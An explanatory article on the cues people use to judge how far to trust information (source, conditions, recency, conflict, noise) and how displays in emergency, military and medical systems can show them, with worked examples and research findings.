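# Cues for judging how far to trust information, and how to display them in automated systems

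## The five cues and what calibrated trust means

People rarely verify information before they act on it. They judge how far to believe it from features of the information and how it reaches them, such as who supplied it, how old it is and whether anything contradicts it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and automated systems, call these features cues. Cues matter to designers because much of the information in a cockpit, hospital or control room arrives through a display, and the display's designer decides which cues the reader sees.

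Suppose an ambulance driver has to cross a flooded river and receives two messages saying "the bridge is passable." One is signed by M. Hartley, the county's bridge engineer, and is marked as sent an hour ago. The other is a line in a summary with no author or date. Both may be true, and whoever wrote the summary may even have copied Hartley's message. But only the first message lets the driver ring Hartley to ask whether "passable" covers a five-tonne ambulance, and only the first tells her how long the water has had to rise since it was sent. If the water is rising fast, she can decide that the message is too old to rely on, so the signature and time can give her reason to trust it less as well as more.

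### The list and where it comes from

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, lists five cues that people typically use to decide how much to trust a system's information. The list appears in Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), an article on the difficulties people have working with AI.

| Cue | Everyday example | Instrument example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A friend who ate at the restaurant recommends it, or the restaurant's own advertisement does | A ship's position from satellite navigation, or one the crew worked out from speed and heading |
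| Conditions under which the data arose | A witness saw the car at noon from ten metres, or at night through rain | A blood-oxygen clip on a warm finger, or on a cold one with little blood flow |
| Recency | A bus timetable from this month, or from two years ago | A radar track from the latest sweep, or one with no return for forty seconds |
| Conflicting data | Two guests remember different starting times for the same party | The two pilots' airspeed indicators differ by 30 knots |
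| Noise or ambiguity | A voicemail on which "fifteen" might be "fifty" | A depth reading that jumps by two metres from ping to ping, or a clean echo that fits a rock as well as a wreck |

A reliable source can easily give wrong information under bad conditions. For example, a good thermometer in direct sun gives a wrong air temperature. The reader has to know where the thermometer hung to recognize the error, and knowing its make doesn't help.

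How much the age of information matters depends on how fast the thing it describes changes. Suppose the water was 30 cm below the bridge deck when Hartley looked, and has risen 20 cm an hour since. It will reach the deck an hour and a half after the visit. Hartley's figure for the load the bridge can carry, from the same visit, may stay accurate for months. A display that greyed out everything older than an hour would be right to grey out the water level, but it would also grey out a load figure that is probably still good.

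Conflict exists only between readings, so a person who sees a single merged value cannot detect it. Noise and ambiguity are listed together but call for different remedies. Noise is scatter, and more readings will usually average it out. An ambiguous reading can be steady and still fit two states of the world. If an echo could come from either a rock or a wreck, more echoes like it will not show which one is there.

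Endsley credits the list to the second edition (2012) of *Designing for Situation Awareness*, her textbook with D. G. Jones. She also credits the book with the related design principle that a system's displays should give people insight into these factors, so that they can understand how much confidence the information deserves. The third edition has a chapter on the subject, "Confidence and Uncertainty in SA and Decision Making", where SA stands for situation awareness. The five cues in the table follow the one-sentence list in Endsley's article, where she uses it to argue that conversational AI hides these cues. Longer lists of such qualifiers exist under the name "meta-information".

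A cue can also mislead. Endsley gives the example of social media recommendation systems. People may take the "similar" content these systems offer as more authentic than it is because they do not know how the systems choose it. She also discourages describing AI systems as "intelligent" or "autonomous" because these words promote unrealistic expectations. People judge a product's output by its name, but the name is not evidence of whether a particular output is right.

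### Belief, trust and reliance

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen systematic reviews of how researchers measure situation awareness, the term in the textbook's title. All fourteen referred to Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving information in the environment, comprehending it, and projecting how things will change. The ambulance driver perceives the message and the brown water, comprehends that a vehicle of her weight can cross now, and projects whether the bridge will still be open when she comes back with a patient. A missing date does little harm to perception but a great deal to projection.

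Moens and colleagues report complaints that situation awareness lacks an agreed operational definition, that it is merely a label for assorted mental activities, and that its three levels oversimplify processes that run together in practice. A designer can ignore most of this dispute and treat the levels as three things a display should help a person do. The dispute matters more to anyone measuring situation awareness, so it bears on the evidence below.

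Information confidence and system confidence are easy to confuse. Information confidence is how strongly a person believes that a piece of information is correct. System confidence is the system's estimate, in numbers, words or graphics, of how likely its output is to be correct. If a flood-mapping system shows a road as "passable, 85%", the 85% is system confidence. The driver may know that the nearest water gauge is ten kilometres upstream and put her information confidence at 60%. She may be right to do so, because the system's figure is one more cue for her to weigh alongside the five.

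Trust is broader than belief in one reading. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See called trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They used "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" to mean whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the machine as a whole.

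An example with numbers shows why the finer grain matters. A camera system reads the water level correctly 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and a third of its readings come from fog. Overall it is right in

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.6 = 0.8$$

of cases. A driver who gives every reading 80% belief has matched the average exactly. She also believes every foggy reading too much and every clear one too little. Calibrated trust, in the sense that matters for a decision, is trust that matches the reliability of the system or the information in the case at hand, and to get there the driver has to know whether there was fog at the camera. That is the second cue in Endsley's list.

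Reliance means acting on a system's output. Overreliance is acting on wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A driver may distrust the camera and still cross because the patient is dying and there is no other bridge. The camera is right in 80% of cases, so someone who accepts every reading overrelies in the other 20%. Rejecting every reading eliminates overreliance but causes underreliance in 80% of cases. A general warning such as "this system can make mistakes" may move people from accepting readings towards rejecting them, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Reducing both requires something the person can see that differs between right and wrong readings.

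The word "calibrated" also applies to probabilities, with a different meaning. A stated probability is calibrated if it comes true as often as it says:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

If a system's confidence numbers are calibrated, about 140 of every 200 claims it marks 70% should turn out right. Anyone with a record of outcomes can check this without asking users. Calibrated trust is a property of the person using the system, and either kind of calibration can exist without the other. If the camera system printed "80%" beside every reading, it would be calibrated, but the driver could not tell from the number whether a reading was made in fog or clear weather. If it printed 90% in clear weather and 60% in fog, it would also be calibrated, and the number would help her, provided she looked at it and believed it.

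### Why people need cues from outside

According to Endsley, people who believe their situation awareness is poor act conservatively and gather more information. This is a good safeguard, but it doesn't remove the need for cues, because it works only when people know their awareness is poor.

In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley tested whether people know how much they know about a situation. Objective measures ask a person questions with right and wrong answers, such as where the nearest aircraft is, often while a simulation is paused. Subjective measures ask the person to rate her own awareness. If people could judge their own awareness accurately, the two measures would be closely correlated. In her 2023 summary, Endsley describes the correlation as very poor.

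She gives several reasons, which do not all call for the same remedy. Some concern learning. People get limited feedback on how good their awareness was, and the link between awareness and outcome is probabilistic. A driver who misjudges the bridge will usually get across, and she may conclude that she judged it well. Other reasons concern the judgment itself. Some people overestimate their abilities (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and the brain uses different structures for assessing confidence than for the awareness being assessed. The rest concern information that people lack. They sample selectively, work from poor mental models of the system, and do not know what they are missing. A display can help most with this last group. A field that reads "time of report: unknown" shows the driver a gap that she would otherwise have had to think of herself. A display will do little for the feedback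 problem, which calls for training and for telling people afterwards how things turned out.

Moens and colleagues examined the fourteen reviews and found the same divergence. Some studies reported moderate correlations between the most common self-rating questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, and objective questions, but most found no significant correlation. However, all the evidence they found on the validity of self-ratings came from Endsley's 2020 analysis, so it does not independently confirm that analysis. They also found no evidence in those reviews on whether the questionnaire gives consistent results. Inconsistent measurement lowers the observed correlation. By the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two instruments' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of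 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the divergence, and people may know their own state somewhat better than the raw correlations suggest.

Another criticism of self-ratings supports the case for cues. Moens and colleagues report Endsley's argument that self-ratings reflect people's workload and their confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This is a problem for a test of the questionnaire, but it is close to what a designer most needs to know, because people act on their confidence, which appears to follow actual awareness only loosely.

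Research on other abilities supports this. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses, compared people's ratings of their own academic, medical, sporting and other skills with objective measures of performance. The effects in the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. If these are read as correlations and squared, self-ratings accounted for between under 1% and about 40% of the variation in performance. People clearly have some insight into their abilities, but how much varies greatly with the skill. This evidence applies only by analogy, because lasting skills differ from awareness of a changing situation.

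Hiring more cognitively able operators does not look like an easy way to solve the problem either. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence in complex task performance* used an air traffic control simulation and estimated overconfidence as the gap between subjective and objective situation awareness. It tested whether traits including working memory and control of attention predicted this gap, and found that higher-level cognitive abilities did not.

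Endsley's own real-world example is weaker. In a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46% of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Endsley sees a contradiction and partly explains it by suggesting that awareness under Autopilot becomes more variable, improving when drivers use the freedom to look around and worsening when their attention drifts. But the 46% and the 45% need not be the same drivers, and all four figures are self-reports, so the study cannot show how aware the drivers actually were.

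### What kind of claim the list makes

The evidence on self-judgement supports the view that people need external cues to know when to doubt, but it doesn't show that they need these five in particular. Endsley's article bases the list on a design textbook, and claims that people typically use such cues and that good displays provide insight into them. She introduces the five with the word "including", so there may be others, and she doesn't weight or rank them. The article reports no experiment that tests one cue against another, for example by comparing an undated report from a known source with a recent report from an unknown one.

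It is a synthesis for designers and works best as a checklist. For any item on a display, a reviewer can ask whether the user could find out where it came from, how it arose, how old it is, what disagrees with it and how clean it is. Which of these is worth the screen space depends on the decision the user has to make. The ambulance driver probably needs the time of the report, while an engineer working out the bridge's load limit more likely needs to know who did the survey and how.

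## Working out which cues a decision needs

A display that showed all five cues for every item would bury the items themselves, so the designer has to choose, and can do so in five steps:

1. Name the decision, who makes it and by when.
2. List the information the decision rests on.
3. For each item, ask what would make the user distrust it.
4. Find out whether the system holds that qualifier, could calculate it, or lacks it.
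5. Decide whether to show the qualifier always, on request, or only when it could change the decision.

### Starting from the decision

Much of the reasoning behind these steps comes from research on command and control (C2), the direction of military or emergency operations. In *The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems*, Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2006) combined their studies of five kinds of work: army intelligence, small-unit manoeuvres, the management of sensor fields, the effect of weather on missions, and wildfire response in the western United States. They interviewed experienced practitioners about difficult decisions they had faced. They also worked with the experts to write hypothetical scenarios with sparse, noisy or conflicting data, and asked what the experts would decide at various points. Writing the scenarios helped the experts express knowledge they would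 otherwise have struggled to put into words. The paper doesn't say how many experts took part, so it is more useful for identifying what practitioners attend to than for estimating how often they do.

Pfautz and colleagues distinguish data, meta-data, information and meta-information. Data are what a person, sensor or algorithm puts out, such as Bill's report of his location. Meta-data qualify data, such as the time of Bill's report (14:00). Information is an input to a decision, such as crosswinds at the launch site for a commander deciding whether to fly. Meta-information qualifies information in a way that affects what someone reads first, understands or decides. For example, a commander who learns that the enemy's reported position is 30 hours old may send a scout before moving.

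An example with two sensors shows why it helps to distinguish information from meta-information. One sensor reports 42.2 decibels, with an error of ±0.4, and the other reports 32.1 °F, five times a second. A person managing the sensors is deciding whether to move or replace one, so she wants to know where they are, what type they are and whether they work. Her meta-information is the accuracy and recency of that status information. A commander choosing targets has the same readings but wants to know where the targets are, what they are and how many there are. His meta-information is the accuracy and recency of the target information, the area the sensors cover, and whether the sensors work, which the manager treats as information.

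The commander needs to know how far a target might be from its symbol on the map, and perhaps no field in the system contains that. A designer who started from the available fields would probably put "±0.4 dB" on both screens, a number the commander can do little with. Starting from the decision helps the designer see what is missing. It also limits the work, since the possible meta-data for a sensor reading are almost endless.

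### What would make the user distrust each item

People forget things in interviews, so a checklist helps with the third step. Pfautz and colleagues list nine types of meta-information. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, lists eleven types of uncertainty. Most items on both lists fit under Endsley's five cues.

| Cue | Pfautz and colleagues | Chung and Wark |
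|---|---|---|
| Source | Characteristics of the source; reliability of the source; credibility of its content | Credibility; subjectivity (how far the observer influenced the observation); lineage (the path the information took) |
| Conditions | How the source varies with time, place, weather and processing | Lineage, where processing changed the data |
| Recency | Temporal qualifiers, such as staleness and lag | Currency |
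| Conflicting data | Information context, such as confirming or disconfirming reports | Consistency; interrelatedness (dependence on other information) |
| Noise or ambiguity | Uncertainty; ambiguity | Precision; experimental (the spread of repeated observations); geometric (the region a position lies in) |
| No clear match | Relevance | Accuracy; completeness |

The last row contains relevance and accuracy. Relevance helps a user decide whether to read an item, but has little to do with whether to believe it. The cues help people estimate accuracy, which Chung and Wark define as the difference between observation and reality. Nobody at the display can see this difference directly, because anyone who knew it would correct the reading. A system can at most record how far off similar readings were in the past.

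The list of five questions leaves out completeness. A map with three fires on it doesn't show how much ground the aircraft covered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarizes a fuller model by Endsley and Jones that includes missing data. Designers should therefore add "what is missing?" to the list.

Interrelatedness is also easy to overlook. Two reports that a road is open may both come from one phone call, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. A user who sees no conflict between sources still needs to know whether they are independent.

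Users' concerns may also depend on the mission the designer asks about. In *Data Sources and the Uncertainty of Information (UoI) Experimental Research* (Raglin, Emlet and colleagues, 2022), 26 soldiers at Fort Irwin ranked information, network, devices and visualization by how much uncertainty in each would concern them. For a convoy escort with few expected threats, 13 soldiers ranked information first, nine the network, three visualization and one devices. For the defence of a valley of farming villages, ten soldiers ranked information second, and equal numbers ranked the network first and third. These results suggest that concerns change with the mission, though Raglin and colleagues report counts without a statistical test. Their overall order also puts devices ahead of the network, which is inconsistent with the convoy counts.

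The categories are also too broad to design from. A soldier who ranks "information" first might be worried about a missing report, a corrupted one or an unreliable informant, and each would need a different cue. Chung and Wark caution that the uncertainty displays users prefer don't necessarily improve their decisions. A ranking can show what worries people, but designers learn more by asking about a particular decision, as Pfautz and colleagues did.

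Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing between kinds of uncertainty. In *Tactical decision making under categorical uncertainty with applications to modeling and simulation*, 28 participants at the US Army's staff college made decisions in nine scenarios gathered from veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. Response times depended on whether information was conflicting, or ambiguous or missing, and on how difficult the scenario was. Response times don't show which decisions were better, but a single "uncertain" flag would hide a difference that affected how quickly people decided.

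### When the item comes from an AI system

The five cues mostly concern data, but many items on a modern display are conclusions that software drew from data. The National Academies summarize a model in which uncertainty can enter at four levels: the data, the algorithms that combine and classify them, the projection of future events, and whether a chosen action will have the desired result. A forecast of when a fire will arrive can be wrong despite excellent data if the spread model is poor, and showing that the data are an hour old would not reveal this.

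In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley sorts what a person needs to know about an AI teammate under three headings. Taskwork covers the state of the world and of the system, so far as the task depends on it. Agent covers the AI itself, so that the person can oversee it, and teamwork covers who is doing what. In detail, people should be able to see:

- what information the AI is taking in, how it interprets that information and what it projects;
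- its current mode, its goals and the functions it has at the moment;
- how well it is performing, and how well it can perform in the present situation and in those coming up;
- what it is going to do next;
- the source and reliability of its information, and its confidence in its assessments.

This checklist also needs to be shortened to fit the decision. An officer using a fire-spread model to plan an evacuation needs to know what wind the model assumed and whether it works on steep ground. She probably doesn't need a statement of the model's goals, since it has only one job. If the same software also dispatched fire engines, it would be important for her to know what it was going to do next.

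Researchers have not yet ranked these needs. The National Academies found good support for transparency in general, but the studies displayed such different kinds of information that the committee called for more research on which kinds are most valuable. Until that research exists, the decision at hand is the best guide to what to leave out.

### Finding the qualifier in the system

Once the designer knows which qualifiers the user needs, she has to look for them. Chung and Wark describe three stages at which uncertainty enters: acquisition, when someone measures or samples; transformation, when software processes or merges data; and visualization, when the display filters or draws the data. Systems usually keep the time of an observation after acquisition, but they often lose disagreement between two sensors during transformation, so the designer may have to ask the engineers to keep both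 readings.

Designers can easily forget the visualization stage because nothing is wrong with the underlying data. Chung and Wark mention search results split across pages and map symbols that the software clusters to reduce clutter. In both cases, the user has an incomplete view of a complete database. The display software has a count of the items it left out, so this qualifier is easy to supply.

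If the system lacks a qualifier, someone can start to collect it, the software can estimate it, or the display can mark it as unknown. Pfautz and colleagues suggest combining a sensor's error rate, the temperature and any confirming reports into one confidence value with a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from how one thing depends on another. But Chung and Wark point out that trying to quantify uncertainty can add uncertainty. An error rate from summer tests may produce a precise but badly wrong confidence value in January. In that case, marking the value as unknown would serve the user better.

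### Where users go wrong with qualifiers

People may not use a qualifier well even when they are given the right one. Pfautz and colleagues found three kinds of failure. They recommend that displays explain how and why information was produced and help people combine qualifiers. Their examples also suggest a more specific response to each failure.

A user may fail to notice a qualifier, as when a commander reads a message from headquarters without realizing that it is old. In this case, the designer should put the age next to the message and make it stand out when it matters, because someone who never thought to check the age won't look for a timestamp in a separate log.

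A user may notice a qualifier and misjudge what it implies. For example, an analyst may see that a source is reliable but that this particular message is hard to believe, and then misjudge the message overall. The remedy is to express the qualifier in terms of the task. "May be up to 2 km from here" spares the user the conversion that "Position error 0.02 degrees" requires.

The hardest failure to fix arises when several reports differ in several ways at once. Suppose an officer has to choose a road out of a town threatened by wildfire. Three hours ago a fire crew reported the north road open, and 90% of the crew's reports of this kind are right when they are made. Half an hour ago a resident reported the south road open, and for residents the figure is 70%. If an open road has a 20% chance of closing in any hour, and closed roads stay closed, the chances that each is still open are

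$$\text{north: } 0.9\times 0.8^{3}\approx 0.46 \qquad \text{south: } 0.7\times 0.8^{0.5}\approx 0.63$$

The south road is the better choice, even though the information about it comes from the weaker source. An officer who went by source alone would choose the north road, and few people could do this sum in their heads during an emergency. Software can do it for them, but it should still show the inputs. The 20% is an estimate, and an officer who can see a fire engine parked across the south road should be able to overrule the result.

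### Always, on request, or only when it matters

Pfautz and colleagues advise against always showing every qualifier, because the clutter can make people miss the important ones. They would reserve careful display for close decisions and those with high-risk alternatives. The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and several partners tested whether more information helps. Their 24 participants directed units on a simulated map to capture hidden targets and received one, five or nine reports of each target's location. Each report had a 50% chance of being right and was otherwise one square off. Captures took about 19 seconds on average with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could easily be chance. An algorithm that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the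 extra reports were useful but people failed to use them. Because the study varied the number of reports, it supports combining information for the user more directly than it supports hiding qualifiers.

A second experiment did vary a qualifier, the label on each source. Pairs of participants received reports from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Captures took 13.2 seconds without labels, 11.2 seconds with correct labels and 17.0 seconds with the labels swapped. Only the slowdown from swapped labels was statistically significant. Participants soon found out whether a target was where a source had reported it, so they may have learned which source to believe without a label. An officer who gets no such feedback during an evacuation might gain more from a correct label, but designers should be wary of estimating a missing qualifier because a wrong label can do harm.

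The same experiment compared pairs who saw all of each other's information with pairs who saw only what their own roles required. Full sharing didn't significantly change capture times, but it lowered self-rated situation awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale and trust in the partner from 3.76 to 3.42. Since self-ratings partly reflect confidence, the extra information may have lowered people's confidence but not their actual awareness.

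Other results favour showing more cues. The National Academies report an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) on people working with an AI agent. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Then adding uncertainty information raised correct use by 2% and correct rejection by 14%. The uncertainty information mainly reduced overreliance, without increasing underreliance.

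Pfautz and colleagues suggest letting users choose which cues to see, but they also cite work by Wickens and Yeh (1997) in which a well-designed display of everything was more efficient than one on which users selected what to see. In a 2009 experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Those who could request any or all of several kinds of forecast uncertainty made worse decisions than those who received a fixed set. Display on request also doesn't help users who fail to notice a qualifier, because they have no reason to ask for it.

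None of these experiments compared selective display with constant display of the same qualifiers, and the National Academies list the choice between continuous, sequential and on-demand presentation as an open research question. A reasonable default is to always show qualifiers that often change the decision, and to have the system show those that occasionally change it only when they are relevant. Users can then request background that they might want when they have time.

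If a system shows a qualifier only when it matters, a user who sees none can't tell whether the system checked and found nothing or never checked. A small permanent mark showing when the check took place removes most of the doubt. The rule that triggers the qualifier also needs a margin for error, because it relies on data that may be wrong.

### A worked example: whether to evacuate a town

An officer has to decide whether to order a town's evacuation now or wait. The last aircraft to pass over put the fire's edge 8 km away. A spread model gives its speed as 1.6 km/h, and the emergency plan allows three hours to clear the town. If the fire is $d$ kilometres away when the aircraft sees it and moves at speed $v$, clearing takes $c$ hours and the observation is $a$ hours old, the time she has left to decide is

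$$t = \frac{d}{v} - c - a$$

If the observation is fresh, she has two hours to give the order. If it is 90 minutes old, she has half an hour. If the wind has also sped the fire up to 2 km/h, she should have given the order half an hour ago. For a fire 40 km away moving at the original speed, an observation 90 minutes old would reduce her time from 22 hours to 20.5, and she could safely ignore the difference for now.

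| Information | What would make her distrust it | Does the system hold it? | When to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire's edge is 8 km away | The age of the observation | Yes | Always |
| | Smoke hid part of the edge | Only in the aircrew's notes | When part of the edge went unseen |
| The fire moves at 1.6 km/h | The model's wind differs from the measured wind | Yes, both winds | When the difference cuts the time left by 30 minutes or more |
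| | The model performs poorly on steep ground | In the model's test records | On request |
| The south road is open | Who reported it | Yes | Always |
| | When they reported it | Yes | Always |
| Clearing the town takes three hours | The figure comes from an old drill | Yes, the drill's date | On request |
| | The campsite is full and the plan leaves campers out | No | During the camping season, as "campers not counted" |

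The screen always shows three of the eight qualifiers and shows another three only when they are relevant. A different decision would change the table. For a pilot about to drop water, the screen would always show the qualifier about smoke over the fire's edge and would omit the one about the campers.

Some of these placements are debatable. If the town sits in a steep valley, the model's record on steep ground belongs on the screen, because it affects every forecast the officer will see. The aircrew's notes are also a weak point, because someone has to convert them into a data field before the software can use them. The screen can't show a count of campers that the system never had, but if it shows that the three-hour figure leaves them out, the officer can ring the campsite.

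## Showing where information came from, how it was produced and when

Suppose a resident phones the fire service at 14:05 to report that the south road is open. She is on a hill a kilometre away, looking at the road through smoke. A dispatcher enters the report at 14:20, and an officer's screen shows "South road: open, updated 14:20". The officer can't tell that the report came from a resident, that she was looking through smoke, or that fifteen minutes passed before anyone entered it.

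When a report comes in by phone, somebody has to record who called, what the caller could see and when she looked, because software can't work these out later. Every program that handles the report afterwards has to pass these details on. Whether two readings conflict, or how much a series of readings scatters, can be calculated later as long as the software has kept the readings. If the database has only an "updated" field, the designer can't display the missing details, whatever icon she chooses.

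### Source

People use a source's track record to predict whether a report is right, and a name and phone number to reach someone they can ask about it. Intelligence services have a formal system for rating track records, often called the Admiralty Code because the British Admiralty's intelligence division developed it during the Second World War. Each report gets a letter for the source and a number for the content. NATO uses a version of this system.

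| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on how well the content fits everything else the service knows. The rules require graders to judge the two separately, so a report from a source with a terrible record is graded E1 if others have confirmed it, and a report from a trusted source is graded A5 if it contradicts what the service already knows.

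F and 6 mean that the source or the information can't be judged, not that it is bad. A new informant gets an F because nobody has a record of her, and she may turn out to be excellent. If a designer colours the six letters from green to red, she will look worse than an informant known to lie. Grey or a question mark would be better for both grades.

The separation works less well in practice. In a US Army field exercise reported in 1968, matched grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87% of all ratings. B2 alone made up 74%, so it did very little to distinguish one report from another. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2019) suggest that graders favor B2 because it presents the report as valuable without making them look overconfident. In a follow-up to the field exercise, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answers about half the time when they graded content, and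 much less often when they graded sources. A flow diagram of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

Readers also interpret the grades differently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave 37 US Army captains the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true. Estimates averaged 86% for "completely reliable" and 57% for "fairly reliable", but individual answers for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%. Each captain's answers were fairly consistent between sessions, so most of this spread probably reflects lasting differences in how people interpret the words. If a grader means 80% and a reader understands 40%, neither can tell that they disagree.

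The captains gave content much more weight than source. They put the chance that an A1 report was true at 96% on average, against 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5. A drop of two steps on the source scale counted against a report about as much as a drop of one step on the content scale. When the captains had to choose between a report with the better source and one with the better content, they chose the one with better content 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. In about a third of cases, however, an individual captain's probabilities for the two reports were tied or favored the report the captain hadn't chosen.

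Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected a B source to come with a 2, a C source with a 3 and so on. If graders do the same, a reader who follows the rules and assumes the ratings are independent will count the source's reliability twice. Suppose the south road is as likely to be open as closed, and a source is right 80% of the time in either case. If the source reports that the road is open, the officer's belief that it is open should rise to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. A grader then marks the report "probably true" only because the source is good. If the officer treats this grade as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, she will raise the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% probability that the road is open.

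Samet proposed replacing both scales with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's actual record. This would remove the double counting and the vague words. But the officer couldn't tell from a low number alone what to do about it. If the number is low because nobody knows the source, she can find out more about the source, but if it is low because the report contradicts an aerial photograph, she needs another look at the road. It seems better to show the single number and let her see the reasons for it with one tap. The number also depends on someone checking later which reports were right.

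A later experiment suggests that the label on such a number matters. Researchers funded by Canada's defence department showed 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts only the grades given to reports. The analysts compared three mirrored pairs, such as A5 with E1, in which one report had the better source and the other the better content. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in all three pairs. When asked how likely it was to be accurate, they favoured the better content in one pair and neither report in the other two. Answers from 175 members of the public were broadly similar. "Likely to be correct" is therefore a safer label than "trustworthiness", which draws attention to the source. The analysts' accuracy ratings were also the best predictor of whether they would use the information.

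It isn't clear whether mismatched grades make people's judgements erratic. Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts who saw the same grade twice answered more consistently when the letter and number matched. But their measure of error tended to favour answers near the ends of the scale, where answers for matched grades such as A1 usually fall. When they rescored the data with a measure that mildly penalizes extreme answers, the advantage disappeared. This evidence doesn't justify suppressing mismatched grades, and a mismatched report, such as an A5, may be the most important one of the day.

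For most displays, a count is clearer than a letter grade. "Right in 18 of 20 earlier reports" means the same thing to everyone and shows how many reports the rating is based on. Twenty is a small sample, so the source's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97% (95% Wilson interval). The count should include only reports of the same kind, because a resident who is always right about her own road may know little about the next valley.

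The most common mistake in source displays is probably naming the last carrier of the information instead of its originator. If the entry about the south road is marked "Source: county dispatch", the officer may trust it as much as she trusts the dispatchers, who only typed it in. The display should name the originator first and the carrier second, as in "resident, by phone, via county dispatch". It should also show whether the originator saw the thing or inferred it, for example whether a resident who reports the road open can see the tarmac or only hear traffic.

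Chung and Wark suggest using colour to mark credibility and lineage. They also suggest that a system could present uncertain items through an animated character, because people place less confidence in information from the character than in the same information read as text. This might lower belief by roughly the right amount, but users wouldn't know why they doubted an item or what to check, whereas a line naming the source would give them something to act on. The same effect could also easily be abused to make people trust information more than they should.

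### Giving less weight to a variable source

For measurements, how often a source is right matters less than how far its readings scatter. Suppose two gauges measure the same river. Both are correct on average, but the typical error (standard deviation) is 5 cm for one and 10 cm for the other. If their errors are independent, the best estimate weights each gauge by the inverse of its variance:

$$w_1=\frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}=\frac{1/25}{1/25+1/100}=0.8$$

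The steadier gauge gets 80% of the weight and the other gets 20%, which gives the combined figure a typical error of about 4.5 cm. Averaging the two gauges equally gives a typical error of 5.6 cm, which is worse than using the steadier gauge alone.

People come close to this rule in some perceptual tasks. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked observers to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the experimenters added noise to the image, observers relied less on sight and more on touch, by close to the amount the formula predicts. The experiment had only a few observers. More importantly for designers, the observers could see the noise in the image and didn't have to remember how a source had performed.

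Judging variability from numbers or from tracks on a map seems to be harder. Earlier studies of these tasks found that people estimate averages fairly accurately but underestimate the spread. *Model of variability estimation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coordinator deciding how widely to search for a downed aircraft. If she underestimates the spread of possible crash sites, she will search too small an area, even if she has the centre right. Pfautz and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Wickens, Pringle and Merlo as evidence that people have trouble weighting several sources that differ in their qualifiers.

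People may therefore trust a source less when they can see that it is noisy, but fail to do so when they would have to learn its variability from experience. Printing the typical error beside each reading ("2.10 m, usually within 10 cm") is safer than expecting users to learn it over months of use.

The display also needs to distinguish variability from bias. A gauge that always reads 10 cm too low has a bias but no variability, so anyone who knows about the error can add 10 cm and use the result with confidence. If a constant error is known, the system should correct the reading and record the correction. Any variability will remain, because it can't be corrected in a single reading.

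### Conditions

A source's track record is an average over the conditions in which it was tested. That average can be far from the source's accuracy for a particular reading, so people look at the conditions in which the reading was taken to judge whether the average applies.

Range affects how far a reported position can be trusted. Suppose a lookout's instrument gives the direction of a smoke plume to within one degree. The plume could be up to 87 m to either side of the reported position at 5 km, and up to 349 m at 20 km. A reading accurate enough to send a fire crew to the correct side of a road at 5 km may send them to the wrong side at 20 km, so the display should give the error in metres at the plume.

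A device's accuracy can depend as much on the patient group as on the range. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings from blood-oxygen clips with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. Among clip readings of 92% to 96%, which seem safe or nearly so, the true value was below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients in the study's main group. A nurse who knew only the clip's overall accuracy would trust it too much for Black patients and too little for White patients.

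The same tool's alarms can be right more often in one setting than in another. Suppose software for predicting a dangerous infection catches 90% of true cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. On a ward where 20% of patients have the infection, 69% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where 2% have it, only 16% are right, because most of the alarms are for healthy patients. A "90% accurate" label would be true in both places but would badly mislead the clinic's staff about how far to trust an alarm.

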